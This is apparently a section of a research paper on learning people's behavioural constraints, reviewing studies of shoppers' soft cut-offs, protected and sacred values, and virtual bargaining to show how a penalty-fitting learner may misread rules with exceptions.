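A learner that has only seen someone avoid a drug or a park must guess how that person would respond to a larger benefit. Psychologists and market researchers can instead ask people to name a limit or judge a forbidden act, and then vary how much people would give up by keeping to the limit. Their results bear on the stakes test's assumption that a person's penalty stays fixed, or at least changes predictably, as the benefit grows.

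### Limits that shoppers set for themselves

Shoppers often shorten a long list of products by setting a minimum requirement, such as ten hours of battery life for a laptop, and ignoring every product that falls short. *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment* (Huber and Klein, 1991) showed that people adjust these cut-offs to the products on offer, even though the cut-offs look like hard constraints. Participants set stricter cut-offs when the information about an attribute was more reliable. They also set stricter cut-offs when products that were strong in one attribute tended to be strong in others, rather than weak.

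The effect of correlation makes sense if people use cut-offs to save effort. A shopper who rejects short battery life loses few good laptops if light ones also tend to have long-lasting batteries, but loses most of the light ones if they tend to have short battery life. People adapted only when Huber and Klein told them how the attributes were related, not when they had to work it out from a set of products, so the cut-off depends on what the shopper believes about the market. A learner that infers a ten-hour minimum in one shop and enforces it in another may reject laptops that the shopper would now consider.

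People may also be willing to break a cut-off while it is in force. Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, argued from earlier evidence that people may see their cut-offs as soft, and built a model in which a violation lowers the overall value of the product without ruling it out. For attributes such as price, where less is better, a simple penalty of this kind is

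$$U(x) = V(x) - \sum_k w_k\,\max(0,\;x_k-\theta_k),$$

where $V$ is the ordinary value of the product, $\theta_k$ is the highest acceptable level of attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is the penalty for each unit beyond it. Suppose a shopper names $8 as the most they would pay for a bottle of oil, and each dollar above that carries a penalty worth another $2. A $10 bottle is then as unattractive as a $14 bottle would be to someone without the limit. If $w_k$ is zero, the limit makes no difference, and if it is very large, the limit is practically a hard constraint. When shoppers state $\theta_k$ themselves, the researcher only has to estimate $w_k$ from their choices. MESC-IRL has to work out from behaviour alone both what a person avoids and how much it matters to them.

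Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz added cut-offs to a model of how Canadians choose canola oil. Members of a nationwide internet panel chose between hypothetical oils that differed in price and other attributes, including omega-3 content that might come from genetic modification. Their paper, *The influence of attribute cutoffs on consumers' choices of a functional food*, reports that some people used cut-offs and that including them made the model fit significantly better. Some respondents accepted a loss of utility rather than reject an oil that violated a cut-off, and their willingness to do so varied considerably.

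This variation is a problem for any learner that fits one penalty to a whole group, because that penalty may not describe anyone in the group. The improvement in fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who names a low maximum price probably dislikes spending money on oil in general. Their stated limit would then help predict their choices even if they never used it as a limit.

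### Values that people say they would never trade

Moral limits are a harder test of the idea that every limit carries a finite penalty. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so that people object to taking part in a transaction as well as to its results. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who is asked how many species should be allowed to die out each year and answers none, under any circumstances. Taken literally, this answer implies an infinite penalty for letting a species die out.

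In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven experiments on how firmly people hold the values they call absolute. In one, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable however great the benefits. The students said so in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing kills many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these acts acceptable. They could do so for 53% of the values they had just called absolute, but changed their answer for only 10%.

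In a later online experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for counterexamples to only half of the items. The share of values they called absolute fell from 48% to 34% for those items and stayed about the same for the rest (46% before and 47% after). People seem to look for exceptions only when asked. For example, someone who had thought of a good reason to let a fish species die out did not go on to reconsider child labour.

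The participants in this experiment reconsidered 51 protected values in all. For 18 of them, they found no benefit that would justify the act. For 17, they found one and gave up the claim that no benefit could be enough. For the other 16, they wrote down an acceptable exception but still said the act was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They contradicted themselves if they meant the phrase literally, but people may use it to mean "not for any of the usual reasons".

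In 20 of the 33 exceptions, participants would sacrifice something only to save more of the same thing, such as one species for several others. Only nine named a different kind of benefit, such as saving human lives at the expense of a species. Baron and Leshner warn that the questionnaire may have encouraged this, because its earlier questions were about trades of that sort.

In another experiment, 50 people could choose from a list of ways to qualify their answers. In 38% of cases, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. In 28%, they called it unacceptable as a general rule but allowed exceptions if one was sure enough. They rarely described the same limit as both absolute and open to exceptions (2.5% of cases).

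Infinite penalties also give no basis for choosing between two protected values that conflict. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut government programmes. They used a broader definition of a protected value than in the other experiments. When both programmes served protected values, participants gave one of them priority in 53% of cases, compared with 57% when neither did. In two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, participants thought it would not be immoral to sacrifice either one. They were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% against 12%), and a person who never expects to choose between two values can sincerely call both absolute.

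### Accepting a small risk of a forbidden harm

If a harm has an infinite penalty, so does a one-in-ten-million chance of it, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Baron and Leshner used this fact to test protected values without asking anyone to give them up. They had 49 people decide, as imaginary regulators, whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one in every million people who ate the wheat to the extinction of several species. They counted a value as protected when the participant said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, participants approved the wheat this often:

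| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

An infinite penalty would make every value in the last column zero. Approval also depended on the chance of the benefit. At the lowest risk of harm, approval in the protected cases fell from 43% to 13% when that chance dropped from certainty to one in ten.

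But a single finite penalty, weighted by the probability of harm, does not fit either. Raising the risk from one in ten million to one in 1,000 adds only a thousandth of the penalty, while raising it from one in 1,000 to one in ten adds almost a tenth. A maximum-entropy model fitted to the top and bottom of the last column would therefore predict about 42% approval at a risk of one in 1,000, but the observed figure was 10%. Penalties may differ enormously between people, so that each increase in risk leads another group to withhold approval, or people may judge small risks by their order of magnitude. Baron and Leshner also suggest that people may treat very low probabilities as zero, in which case approving the wheat would not show that they assign the harm a finite penalty.

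To address that possibility, they varied the amount of harm as well as its probability in an experiment with 52 people. The experiment covered ten issues, such as felling old-growth forest or refusing cancer surgery to someone who cannot pay, with between 1 and 125 instances of harm. Participants with protected values still approved more than half the time when there was a one-in-ten-million risk of a single instance. The number of instances affected approval about as much for protected values as for ordinary ones. This conflicts with what people say in the abstract, since those with a protected value for forests tend to claim that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

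The order of the questions also mattered. Participants who began with the specific trade-offs approved 36% of the actions that violated a protected value, while those who stated their values first approved 18%. Baron and Leshner suspect that people try to be consistent with a principle they have just expressed. If so, researchers will find firmer limits if they ask about them before offering a trade.

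Baron and Leshner acknowledge that none of this predicts what people do. Someone may buy a product whose manufacture harms an endangered species, feel guilty about it and still hold the value. A constraint learner given only the purchase as data would infer a low penalty from behaviour that the buyer regards as a lapse.

### Exceptions that the other person would accept

The benefit of breaking a rule also affects whether people think somebody else may break it. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) told 360 online participants about a wealthy stranger who offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, such as by painting the mailbox blue, spilling bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead. Each participant judged ten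 kinds of damage at one level of offer.

Acceptance rose with the offer and fell with the damage. To measure the damage, the researchers asked another 100 people how much money a homeowner would demand before agreeing to it. The fitted coefficients were 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of the compensation. So if the homeowner would demand ten times as much, the offer has to be about 36 times as large to keep the act equally acceptable.

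Levine and colleagues explain this apparent price by virtual bargaining, in which people imagine the negotiation that Hank and his neighbour would have if they could talk, and permit the act if the two would reach a deal. A larger offer makes a deal more likely because Hank can afford to compensate the neighbour. The researchers therefore also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour afterwards. Someone who cares only about total benefit has no strong reason to tie the payment to the damage, whereas a negotiated deal might cover the cost of repairs or split the money equally. Levine and colleagues conclude from their studies as a whole that neither fixed rules nor outcomes alone can explain the judgments.

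Many participants did not respond to the benefit. Acceptance rarely passed 50% for any sum, and 59.7% of participants called every case they saw impermissible. The design can't show how many of them would refuse at any price, because each participant saw only one offer. Someone who rejected all ten cases at $100 might have accepted some at $1 million.

Virtual bargaining is part of a broader theory that Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) set out in *Resource-rational contractualism*. In this theory, the ideal way to make a decision that affects others is to negotiate with all of them, and people approximate the outcome of that negotiation with less effort, often by following a rule. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have since worked towards a probabilistic model of the imagined negotiation. Such a model could be more useful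 to a learner than a penalty on damaging property, because it could predict which damage the owner would agree to.

### A steep price or a rule with exceptions

These results could mean that people who say "never" give the limit a very large but finite weight, in which case a large enough benefit of any kind should change their minds. They could also mean that these people hold a real prohibition with exceptions, in which case the reason for breaking it matters, and a large benefit alone is not enough.

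Imagine two walkers who both say they would never cross the park. One has a fixed penalty of 30 minutes for crossing. The other follows a rule against crossing, except in an emergency or with the owner's permission. In an emergency, each minute saved is worth ten ordinary minutes to either of them. They would behave as follows:

| Trip | Penalty of 30 minutes | Rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
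| Ordinary, crossing saves 4 minutes | goes round | goes round |
| Ordinary, crossing saves 40 minutes | crosses | goes round |
| With permission, crossing saves 4 minutes | goes round | crosses |
| Emergency, crossing saves 4 minutes | crosses | crosses |

A large saving on an ordinary trip distinguishes the two walkers, and so does permission to cross on a trip where crossing saves little. Emergencies don't distinguish them, because they raise the stakes and provide an exception at the same time.

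A learner with one penalty for crossing will predict the first walker well once its data include stakes of around 30 minutes. With the second walker, it will fit an average penalty that is wrong for every trip. Suppose crossing always saves 4 minutes, and the walker crosses on all 10 recorded trips with permission and on none of the 90 without it. With a choice precision of one per minute, the fitted penalty is $4+\ln 9 \approx 6.2$ minutes, and the model predicts a 10% chance of crossing on every trip, with or without permission. If crossing without permission would save 40 minutes, the model predicts a crossing with near certainty, although this walker would go round.

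The engineer can fix this by adding a feature for crossing without permission. The learner would then have no reason to penalise permitted crossings, and the penalty for crossing without permission would grow without limit, as it does for any feature that never appears in the record. But the engineer has to know beforehand that permission matters, and real exceptions can be hard to list. A rule may also cover less than its wording suggests. Baron and Leshner cite a survey in which 89% of Americans believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups such as the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They point out that these answers may be consistent, since a right to speak need not include a right to airtime.

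The wheat experiment supports the view that people's limits can be outweighed, because people who had ruled out any harm still responded to its probability and to the likelihood of a benefit. The exceptions people came up with themselves fit a rule better, since most involved saving more of the same thing. For example, someone who would let one species die out to save ten others is not necessarily willing to do so for money.

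A model that assigns a fixed penalty to crossing a limit has trouble explaining why people choose differently when the presentation changes but the benefits don't. According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often accept a forbidden trade once somebody describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two things of great moral importance. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules influenced their approval of harmful decisions when they judged each decision alone. When they judged both options side by side, total harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not. A model that learns from people's choices could therefore infer a rule when they face the options one at a time and a trade-off when they see the same options together.

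Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios and varied the wording of the outcomes. Framing strongly affected participants with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones. This counts against Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", at least for the most committed people.

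Tanner and Medin also found that protected values were more often linked to a duty to act than to a ban on acting. A constraint learner could wrongly infer a ban from behavior driven by such a duty, just as it could infer that someone was avoiding a shorter street when they took a longer one to pass a good bakery.

### Refusing to consider the trade

Some people reject a trade without working out whether it would be worth it. Their choices may be identical to those of someone who would accept only a very high price, but they differ in how they reach the decision and react to the offer. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with something like money is wrong. On their theory, a person who seriously considers what a friendship is worth in dollars has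 already damaged it, whatever the answer.

The researchers first asked 127 students from political groups about buying and selling various things. Trades in votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans provoked more outrage than ordinary purchases such as food (4.48 versus 2.68 on a seven-point scale), but they hardly bothered libertarians. Whether people refuse to consider a trade therefore depends partly on their politics, so a learner cannot assume that all demonstrators treat the same trades as off limits.

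In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director named Robert. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for equipment and salaries. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Participants' outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, although the choice and its result were the same. Participants were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about a long deliberation over money, perhaps because they felt that even thinking about such a trade called for amends.

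People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so readers may have concluded that Robert's price for a child's life was close to $1 million, which could explain part of this effect. But the effect reversed in another version, in which Robert had one liver and two dying boys. Readers were less outraged if he took a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). They objected to weighing a life against money but approved of careful thought when both options were lives. The experiment did not separate the time Robert took from how hard he found the decision. It also measured reactions to someone else's choice, so it can't show how people in Robert's position decide.

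Decision times might still help distinguish someone who attaches a large penalty to an action from someone who refuses to consider it. In models such as decision field theory, where preferences accumulate until one option reaches a threshold, a choice takes longest when the options are nearly equal. A walker with a penalty of 30 minutes should therefore take longest to decide when crossing the park would save about 30 minutes. A walker who never considers crossing should choose the detour equally quickly whether crossing would save 4 minutes or 40. Demonstrations that record only states and actions don't include these decision times.

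Surveys that ask people to put a price on nature have the same problem. Satterfield describes critics who see the many "protest zeros" in such surveys, and sums too large for anyone to pay, as signs that some values cannot be priced. Someone asked what they would pay to save a forest may write zero because they reject the question. A program that treats the answer as a price would infer that the forest is worth nothing to them.
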